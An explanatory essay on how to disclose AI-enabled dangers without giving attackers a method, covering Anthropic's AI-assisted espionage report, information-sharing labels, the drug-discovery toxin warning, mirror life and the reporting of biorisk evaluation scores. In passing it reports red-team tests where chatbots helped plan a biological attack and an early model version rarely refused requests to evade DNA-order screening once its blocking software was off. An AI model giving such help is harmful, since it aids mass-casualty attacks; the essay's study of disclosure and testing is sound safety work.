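Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's cyberattack paper offered defenders nothing they could act on. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that ways to detect them already existed, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another security specialist, who goes by djnn, listed what a threat report normally includes, such as the attackers' websites, file fingerprints, tools and the addresses behind their emails. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn's unanswered questions, including who was at risk and how a security team could spot an AI agent in its network. It also points out that the security firm Volexity had included such indicators in a report on another suspected Chinese group a month earlier.

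Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Anthropic had also notified the authorities and, where it thought this appropriate, affected organisations.

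This probably reached most of the victims Anthropic knew about, but the company could see only what the group did through Claude. If the group had also used other means to attack a small manufacturer that had no agreement with Anthropic, the manufacturer would have had nothing to search for.

Keeping the indicators private might have protected victims' identities or the methods Anthropic used to trace the group. It could have done little to hide the investigation, because Anthropic had started banning the group's accounts weeks earlier. The indicators may also have been less useful than the critics assumed. The group relied mostly on common security tools, so a search for those tools would also have flagged companies testing their own defences. And if Beaumont was right that defenders could already detect the techniques, they had less need for new indicators. Still, a public list of the attackers'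 addresses would have had little downside, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several of its cases.

Some critics wanted Anthropic to publish riskier information. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attack but said defenders would learn more from prompts, code samples and failures. These would help settle how much the AI had contributed, but they would also give imitators material to copy and show them which parts still needed a human. Indicators, such as an address in a log, carry neither risk, so the reasons for withholding prompts don't apply to them.

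### The Traffic Light Protocol

Private sharing works better if recipients know whom they may tell. Security teams often mark information using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams. Suppose a security agency discovers that criminals are attacking hospitals through their booking software:

| Label | Who may receive the information | What the agency might share |
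|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the conversation | Evidence that criminals are inside one hospital's network |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A weakness in how that hospital set up its software |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Settings that the hospital's clients must change too |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Addresses the criminals are using |
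| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install the latest update |

The labels let the agency publish its advice while keeping the evidence within a smaller group. They depend on trust, because a label is only a request. They can also be too strict. A hospital that receives the criminals' addresses marked AMBER can't warn a nearby hospital without permission, even though the two may run the same software.

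### Could Anthropic's partners warn others?

A similar problem arose with Project Glasswing. In 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had learned participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He understood that it prevented them from telling any other organisation about the critical flaws they found. He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that relied on similar software (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He wanted Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement, but accepted that there should be "an appropriate vetting process" for those who received the findings. He also urged OpenAI to let participants in its cybersecurity programme share what they found.

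Anthropic said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", according to CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. The denial is narrower than it sounds, because the company also said its agreements with partners included confidentiality protections. Partners had asked for these because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

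By 18 May Anthropic had relaxed its position. Partners could now generally say they were taking part and, at their discretion, share their findings, tools and code. CNA reports that they could tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms, which usually give developers time to fix a flaw first. The new policy went further than Gottheimer's letter, which had asked only for sharing with trusted organisations.

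His office said the change followed the letter. But CNA reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before the announcement, and the published letter is undated, so it isn't clear how much difference the letter made.

Gottheimer was right that a contract shouldn't stop a hospital from warning its neighbours, but he treats all flaws alike in his letter. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that a bank wrote for itself, only the bank can fix it, and telling other banks mostly creates more chances for a leak. If the flaw is in software that many hospitals use, the developer needs the full details. The other hospitals may need to know only to take the system off the internet until there is a patch. None of them has to know which hospital found the flaw, so partners can share much of this information and still have the confidentiality they wanted.

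The new policy also allows partners to warn others but does not require them to. A large company may keep quiet because it fears embarrassment or has no reason to help a competitor.

### The duty to warn

Under a 2015 directive, a US intelligence agency that has credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or have someone else do so.

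An agency can decide not to warn someone if:

- the person already knows about the threat;
- the person is a terrorist, drug trafficker or violent criminal, or is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict;
- a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, intelligence sources or operations;
- the information came from a foreign government that has an intelligence-sharing relationship with the United States, and a warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources or operations;
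- there is no reasonable way to reach the person.

The directive wouldn't cover most AI misuse, because fraud and data theft don't threaten anyone's life. Most warnings about AI capabilities are also too general to identify a victim. But AI companies could adopt a similar rule for cases where they learn exactly who is in danger, as Anthropic did when it investigated the espionage campaign.

A company would be more tempted to overuse the exception for sources than any other, because almost any warning reveals something about how the company monitors its users. It could usually leave that detail out. For example, if a company sees a user asking its model to help rob a particular jeweller on Friday, it can tell the police and the jeweller about the plan without explaining which of its systems detected the request.

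## Naming the kind of risk and leaving out the method

An author who has decided to leave out the method still has to decide how much else to say. Suppose an AI gardening assistant called Trellis can help people cheat at giant pumpkin contests by hiding weights inside their pumpkins. The association that runs the contests could publish any of these warnings:

| Level | The warning | Who can now act | What a cheat has learned |
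|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | "AI can help people cheat at vegetable shows." | Hardly anyone, though organisers can ask for more information | That it might be worth asking an AI |
| Category, actor and consequence | "Contestants with no special skill can use AI to make giant pumpkins weigh more than they should. Any show that judges by weight could give its top prize to a cheat." | Organisers can cut the winner open before they pay, and sponsors can insist on it | Which contests to enter, and that beginners can manage it |
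| Category and the step that AI makes easier | "Cheats have always been able to hide weights in pumpkins, but judges used to spot the repaired skin. AI can now help make a repair that judges miss." | Judges can stop relying on the skin, and AI developers know which requests to refuse | That the old obstacle has gone, and what to ask for help with |
| Full method | "Cut a plug from the base, fill the hollow with wet sand, photograph the skin from six sides, and ask Trellis to design a patch to print and glue over the cut." | Researchers can repeat the test, and Trellis's developer can check that a fix works | Everything |

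Adding the actor and the consequence helps organisers most. It gives them an almost complete remedy when before there was nothing they could do, and the warning still doesn't explain how to hide a weight.

Naming the step that AI makes easier helps mainly when defenders rely on a check that no longer works. A judge who hadn't heard about the repairs might inspect the skin, find nothing wrong and award the prize. The association could prevent that mistake by adding "cut the winner open even if the skin looks perfect" to the less detailed warning. This advice hints at the repair, since advice usually reveals something about the danger, but it doesn't tell cheats that AI is good at such repairs.

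Only researchers and Trellis's developer need the full method, and the association can write to them.

### The software that looked for poisons

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a three-page warning about chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains that a Swiss arms control conference had invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how people could misuse AI in its field. Urbina and his colleagues said they had never considered this before. To prepare, the company had its software seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours the software had generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that it rated as even more toxic. The company didn't make any of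 them.

The researchers disclosed the kind of harm, the type of software, the time it took and the number of molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, says they withheld operational detail because they meant their paper as a warning, not instructions. They published because they wanted to alert other drug researchers, who aren't trained to think about misuse.

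This corresponds to the pumpkin warning that names the step AI makes easier, but it revealed more. The review says the redirection took little more than a change of sign in the software's objective, so a chemist who already had similar software could probably work out the rest from a one-sentence summary. The omitted details were a bigger obstacle to people without the software or the training. Anyone hoping to use the results as a weapon would also have had to make the molecules, which the experiment did not test.

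Some people thought the paper exaggerated the danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical agents. King's College London added to that impression by describing the 40,000 molecules as highly toxic. The review more carefully notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the new molecules were poisonous. The paper could have made that distinction clear to everyone without helping an attacker.

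The paper mostly recommended steps for scientists, such as more ethics training, discussion at conferences, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. One early response came from a scholar, Sam Weiss Evans, who used the paper in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, to lobby a US commission on biotechnology that Congress had already set up. He argued that government oversight concentrates on lists of known pathogens and so misses new threats like the one in the paper. The commission could consider his argument without the details that Urbina and his colleagues withheld.

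### Mirror life

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) gave far more detail. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same-handed versions. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. The paper warned that immune systems might largely fail to respond to such a bacterium, and that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, could not be ruled out.

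The 38 authors included scientists who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had started out sceptical of the danger. They asked funders not to support attempts to make mirror organisms and said nobody should permit such research, but they wanted most work on mirror molecules to continue.

They also released a technical report, 300 pages long according to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse), on how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they could do. They wanted other scientists to look for mistakes in it, and *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) describes events planned in France, Britain and Singapore for that purpose.

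The article contains a lot of information about something so dangerous, but it describes possible routes to making a mirror bacterium only in general terms, and nobody had a complete procedure to withhold. It estimates that creating a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, a lot of money and major technical advances. That was the reason for publishing the warning early. It also made publication safer, since hardly anyone could use the information yet, although it will still be public when more people can.

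Policymakers and funders responded, though not as strongly as some of the warning's supporters wanted. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders ruled out paying for research to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British funding body UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and by February 2026 there was still no moratorium. The warning also reached legislators. Esvelt (2025), in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides on a California State Assembly website, quotes the warning's sentence about lethal infections, which contains no method.

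An earlier warning seems to have achieved less. In 1992, scientists wrote about the danger in the same journal and urged anyone thinking of creating such life to consider the risk in detail first. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. The extra detail in the 2024 warning doesn't fully explain the better response, because the technology was also much closer and many of the authors were prominent. But the 2024 warning included a request that a funder could simply agree to.

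The warning about mirror bacteria also gave critics specific claims to test. Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on the bacteria, while the evidence that they could evade immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratory experiments to settle the question about immune systems, which would not require anyone to make a mirror bacterium.

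The warning about mirror life could present evidence that such organisms would be harmful without explaining how to make them. This is often harder for AI, because the best evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous help is an answer that contains that help.

David Relman, one of the 38 authors, ran into this problem when an AI company hired him to test a chatbot. He told The New York Times that in the test it had helped plan a biological attack with many casualties (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics in case they inspired someone. He also wouldn't name the chatbot, because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker, so readers couldn't ask the company about the safeguards it had added, which he considered insufficient.

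Other scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of their conversations with chatbots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the transcripts did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Seven experts read them for the newspaper, but its readers couldn't judge for themselves who was right.

### When the idea is the missing piece

Leaving out the method works only if the method is the hard part. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online essay on biological risks, worry that attackers may lack ideas. Biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than attackers, and probably outnumber them, so they are likely to have more of the dangerous ideas.

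Suppose 1,000 gardeners would cheat if they knew how. If only ten of them would ever think of hiding a weight in a pumpkin, and half of those who think of it could do it, five will cheat. A warning that mentions hidden weights could raise that number to 500, even if it leaves out the method. But if all 1,000 have already thought of it and only five are able to do it, the same warning creates no new cheats, and the association needs to keep the method secret.

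One of the anonymous experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed says that in the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was one of the most closely guarded secrets, along with its design. The same expert thinks that acknowledging that some biological harm is possible can be the most dangerous disclosure, and would publish even broad categories of threat only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience.

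Careless people can also act on an idea. Australia used a virus to control rabbits, but New Zealand's government refused permission to do the same. The virus began to spread there anyway in 1997, and Crawford and colleagues report that the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in.

Another expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews replies that people able to exploit advances in biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature, so a theoretical possibility won't be news to them, and that people without those skills will find it very hard to do anything with a new idea. This expert had looked at the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and decided to publicise the risk because governments had solutions available and weren't paying enough attention.

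That reply works for experts and complete beginners, but it leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who are able to use an idea they would not have thought of themselves. AI may be increasing the number of such people.

A third expert argues that an accurate account of how hard it is to build a biological weapon would put people off trying. The expert thinks attackers are more likely to be excited by a claim that someone could kill a billion people from a garage than by a description of years of expensive work that would probably end in arrest. This is good advice when the work really is that hard, but it is less useful for a warning that AI has removed one of the obstacles. A detailed list of the remaining obstacles would show an attacker where to look for help.

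The best guide to whether a risk is safe to name is probably how much work remains for someone who has the idea. Mirror life needs a decade of advances, so naming it was fairly safe. Urbina and his colleagues needed less than six hours of computing to carry out their idea, though turning the results into a weapon would take much more work. If little work remains, an author should look for advice that gives no hint of the idea. For example, the pumpkin association could introduce several new checks at once, including cutting open the winner. If no such advice exists, it's better to tell only the people who can fix the problem.

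### Biosecurity researchers who object to secrecy

Some people who work on biological threats think their field is already too secretive. One expert told 80,000 Hours that when they entered biosecurity, they found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem because nobody would spell it out. The expert said secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and makes outsiders doubt whether the worries are justified.

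Another expert thinks a few people have used concerns about information hazards to gain a lot of power in the field. The expert has found too many errors in the reasoning of theirs that could be checked, on other subjects, to think they deserve that much trust. The expert suspects that these people's threat models also contain severe mistakes, but can't point to any without seeing the threat models.

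These are anonymous opinions from 11 people, so they can't show how common the problem is. Readers also can't check the accusation about power, just as the expert can't check the threat models. But mistakes do go uncorrected when few people can look for them, as happened with the botulinum toxin whose sequence researchers withheld in 2013.

Secrecy can also end an argument that should continue. Crawford and colleagues complain that someone can stop a discussion by calling it an information hazard and then refuse to explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too. As an example of a conversation worth having, they describe a graduate student in the 1970s who mentioned that her laboratory might experiment with a virus that causes tumours in small animals. Others objected and raised dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.

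Even people whose job is to stop attacks may not get the information they need. One expert says the US government gives companies that screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it believes are dangerous, in case the rest leak. The companies then have to spot dangerous orders without knowing everything they should look for.

Others in the field would discuss threats openly but never explain how to carry them out. One expert, who thinks people underestimate bad actors, says "we have to talk about these threats" but avoids step-by-step descriptions and very specific ideas. Another gets irritated when colleagues find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to scientific data, proposing to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data, review the restrictions regularly,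 and keep data open in almost every other area.

The critics of secrecy aren't asking anyone to publish recipes, so this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The expert who struggled to define the problem also says there is a big difference between telling a small group and issuing a press release. But talking openly about threats doesn't fully answer the complaint about mistakes, because a mistake may be in the details that everyone agrees to leave out. An author should at least publish the reasons for expecting serious harm, as in the mirror life paper, so that outsiders can check them.

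### Signs of a badly chosen level

A warning is too vague if its intended readers can't name a protective step after reading it. An author can test this by showing a draft to a few of them and asking what they would do next. If hospital managers say they would "be vigilant", the draft needs better advice or more detail about who is at risk.

A warning is too specific if specialists can use it to reconstruct the method. To test this, an author can ask a few trusted specialists who haven't seen the research to read the draft and describe how they would carry out the attack. They should have as much time as a serious attacker would, and access to anything already public about the finding. A second group should try without the draft, because some specialists could work out the method anyway. If only the group with the draft finds the method, the author should cut the details that revealed it.

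A draft warning can help people who want to misuse AI without helping anyone stop them. Suppose the pumpkin association announces that AI can now disguise a repaired skin, but doesn't suggest cutting the winning pumpkin open to check. Cheats now know which step to ask AI for help with, while judges know only that they can't rely on looking at the skin. The association should remove the sentence about the skin and tell judges to cut the winner open.

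## Reporting test scores without the test content

A developer that can't publish a chatbot's dangerous answers can still publish an aggregate score, which gives the number of right answers across many test questions without revealing the questions. Keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training their models on them to pass the test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, reports only overall statistics for this reason.

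A score on its own can easily mislead people. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. A model that gets 44% has scored about twice the expert average, but most readers who see only the 44% will think it has failed.

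### What readers need to know about a score

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well the model did, how well people did, and what the developer concluded. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a clear report of a bad test or a dangerous model.

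These are probably the most important details for anyone reading a warning:

| Detail | Mistake it prevents | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Trusting a result that a few lucky answers could change | Almost nothing |
| Human score on the same test | Taking a low mark for a weak model | Whether the model beats experts |
| Uncertainty | Treating a small difference as real | Almost nothing |
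| How hard the testers tried | Taking a half-hearted test for a weak model | Perhaps which tools or prompts help, but little from the hours spent |
| Which safeguards were on | Taking refusals for ignorance | How much the safeguards hold back |
| A threshold set in advance | Letting the developer see the result before deciding what counts as dangerous | Very little |

In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a developer tells an outside body before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. Science undergraduates score 60% on the same test, and its multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the students is unlikely to have that skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need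 to do more tests.

Suppose a model scores 55% on this test. With 48 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 69%, so the developer can't rule out a true score above the threshold. With 1,000 questions, the interval is about 52% to 58%, which is entirely below the threshold. Running the same 48 questions ten times would show how much the model's answers vary, but not whether it would score lower on a different 48.

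The testers' effort can matter even more. In another invented example, a model averages 47% under standard conditions and 64% when the testers add supporting software, allow more time and take the best of five attempts. With a threshold of 60%, only the first result would be reassuring.

Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities. If a model could answer 80 of 100 questions but refuses half of those, it may score only 40%, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can get the other 40 answers. Testing without the safeguards only partly solves this, because removing them can damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them. Developers should therefore report scores both with and without safeguards.

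Readers also need some idea of what the questions are like. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question that calls for a detailed procedure for modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the characteristic to be changed, and replace the steps in the model's answer with notes on their length, such as "approx. 600 words". They also put the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a long practical plan, which is much harder than recalling a textbook fact. It is already well known that testers worry about modified pathogens, which is what an attacker would learn from the example.

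If a detail is too dangerous to publish even in this form, a developer can still meet the standard by having an independent body see it and vouch for it.

A developer could fit most of this into a short paragraph:

> With its safeguards off, our model answered 52% of 400 virology questions correctly (95% confidence interval 47–57%). Thirty virologists averaged 35% (30–40%) on the same questions. Four people spent six weeks trying to raise the model's score. Before the test, we told the UK AI Security Institute that we would limit access if the model clearly beat the virologists. Only approved researchers can now use the model.

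### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, all published before the standard existed.

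At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including eight that at least one report fully met. None of the reports met the other seven. (The total is 23 instead of 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and tests graded by another model.)

These totals make each report look more complete than it was, because they combine the best parts of all three. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only eight of 22 for another. The Claude report did no better than 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report no better than five of 19. The companies could have improved their reports by copying each other. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

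No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Fear of helping attackers might explain the first two omissions but is a poor excuse for the third, because "we would have rated this model high-risk if it had beaten experts on two tests" doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic did give thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine them.

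The o3 report also shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI gave its models a version of the virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader might have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio later tested them on the version it recommends, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer:

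| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 scored nine points higher than o1, or about a quarter better. Guessing is one reason scores differ between the formats. On a question with five options, a guess at a single answer is right 20% of the time, but a guess at the correct combination is right only about 3% of the time.

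Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, but they don't explain why the ceiling would be as low as 59%. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. But it did warn readers when it changed another test in the same report. It could also have told them in one sentence, without revealing any questions, that it was using an easier format for this test.

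### How reports from 2026 compare

Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody seems to have graded the 2026 reports against the same criteria, but there are some signs of improvement.

OpenAI now uses harder formats for at least some models. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life sciences research, includes a virology test in which the model has to select several answers. OpenAI has also described some of its private tests usefully without publishing them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of a test that asks a model to predict the results of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have just read the answers. Readers can also see that the test is small, so they should be cautious if a later model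 scores slightly higher.

Outside testers have been clearer about safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) specifies that the organisation tested versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities. But when OpenAI switched off the separate software that blocks dangerous requests, an early version of the model rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio was able to report all of this without publishing the requests.

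SecureBio also published the dates of its testing, which show how rushed it was. It got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. McCaslin and colleagues ask for information like this because a company with only a few days to consider a worrying result may not consider it carefully. Anthropic included a section on testing under time pressure in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

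Publishing how much effort a test allowed has helped outsiders find weaknesses without needing to see the task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. But the reviewers suspect that one test understated the model's ability. Anthropic had reported that people could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model could use a million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. At the prices they cite, the gap looks even bigger, since a million tokens cost about $50 and the people's time was worth $300 to $750.

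The reviewers also complain that Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a few people, including just three experts consulted about the model's help with chemical weapons. A confidence interval can't fix that problem, so a developer should report how many experts it asked and where they disagreed.

According to *Section 2*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts less weight on thresholds that rule a danger in or out. This makes sense if models get nearly full marks on the tests, because a threshold that every new model passes can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, but it leaves more to the company's judgment.

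Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model is no more advanced than the company's most capable one, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a similar comparison. Such comparisons are useful if the company has tested the other model thoroughly. But McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one while the danger keeps rising. Comparing models with human experts gives a baseline that doesn't move in the same way.

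Even a good score can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeatedly giving models 542 biology prompts to see which they refuse. Most models' results stayed about the same over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. That change made the model more useful to honest researchers, but a score for refusing dangerous prompts could also change after a company publishes its report. A warning that quotes such a score should give the test date.

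Gaps in reporting are still common across AI testing. The *Evaluation Cards* project has collected 101,843 test results of all kinds from 5,816 models. On its website, 78% of results lack at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, and wanted every company to run all the tests that any company runs. This would make models much easier to compare, but companies would have to share some hazardous questions with their rivals or with a trusted tester.

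### Whether the scores measure real danger

Even a perfectly reported score may be weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, checked what eight AI companies had reported about biological tests by June 2025 and found reports from only four. They concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Laboratory work requires hands-on skills, equipment and materials, which a written test can't measure well.

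Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative of the common written tests, because it covers practical knowledge that people can't easily look up. Another test asked models to find mistakes that had been deliberately added to published laboratory procedures. It is less informative because a real attacker could read the correct procedure.

They also doubted that fear of helping attackers fully explained the companies' secrecy. For example, Anthropic had measured how much its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for "significant additional risk" appeared to be five times that, or 125%. A score of 125% is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic hadn't given the range. Publishing the highest possible score would not have helped an attacker.

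Anthropic had already conceded part of Ho and Berg's argument. It wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4 that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills. It tightened the model's safeguards anyway, because it couldn't clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, though they didn't consider the tests strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. A company can reasonably take precautions based on an ambiguous score, as long as it doesn't present the score as proof.

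SecureBio's published rules address some of the complaints about secrecy. SecureBio tells readers which settings it used and whether anything it withheld materially affects its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. But clearer reporting can't show whether a written test predicts what people can do in a laboratory. In February 2026, a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* described it as unclear whether models that do well on biology tests also help beginners.

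### A trial with 153 beginners

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks representing steps in making a virus. The models ran without the software that normally blocks dangerous answers, so blocked answers can't explain the results.

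Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, that interval runs from about 16 to about 173 successes with AI. The results are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, making no difference, or more than doubling the number of people who succeed.

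So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, given how few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that AI had no effect.

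Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The earlier range happens to have the same upper limit, but it is for completing all three main tasks.

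The trial supports Ho and Berg's doubts about written tests. The AI group could use several leading models, including o3, which had scored twice as well as expert virologists on SecureBio's test. Yet access to these models did not clearly increase how many beginners finished. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

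Legislators can learn a lot from this trial without seeing the laboratory procedure. They need to know who took part, what help they had, how long they worked, how many succeeded and how uncertain the result is. A fair public summary would be that few beginners succeeded with or without mid-2025 models, and that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. It would be wrong to shorten this to "AI does not help beginners make viruses." The summary should include the date because newer models may help more.

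Hong and colleagues' advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and approved publication. Readers should also know that one of the trial's funders, the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on that board, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

### Whether a high score advertises a model

Attackers could use published scores to choose a model, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have asked the militants why they used these models, but it looks more like they tried whatever was available than picked the one with the best score.

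Anthropic's report on eight months of misuse is also only indirect evidence. According to *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* in The Indian Express, only one case involved the company's newest types of model, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Attackers may not have been looking for the most capable model, may have avoided the newest ones because of stricter safeguards, or may have used them without getting caught.

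An attacker probably learns little from a score if the company already advertises its model as excellent at biology. The risk is greater when a tester ranks many models by how much dangerous help they give. Ho and Berg mention two sets of outside tests that didn't name the models, which keeps the names from regulators and customers as well as attackers. A tester could instead publish the range of scores and give the names to regulators privately.

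The risk of reporting a high score also depends on whether attackers can use the version that got it. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can test a version without safeguards and never release it. A high score for that version gives attackers a reason to try to get past the safeguards, but it doesn't give them the unprotected model. If the company lets people download the model, attackers may be able to remove the safeguards, and the company can't take back the copies. It should therefore finish these tests before release, while it can still keep the model private if the score is high.

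## Pairing a public summary with a restricted briefing

Some officials need to see the evidence behind a published score. One solution is to publish a summary for everyone and also give selected people the details in a restricted briefing, under classification, a contract or another confidentiality rule. Both groups should reach the same conclusion, even though one has seen more of the evidence.

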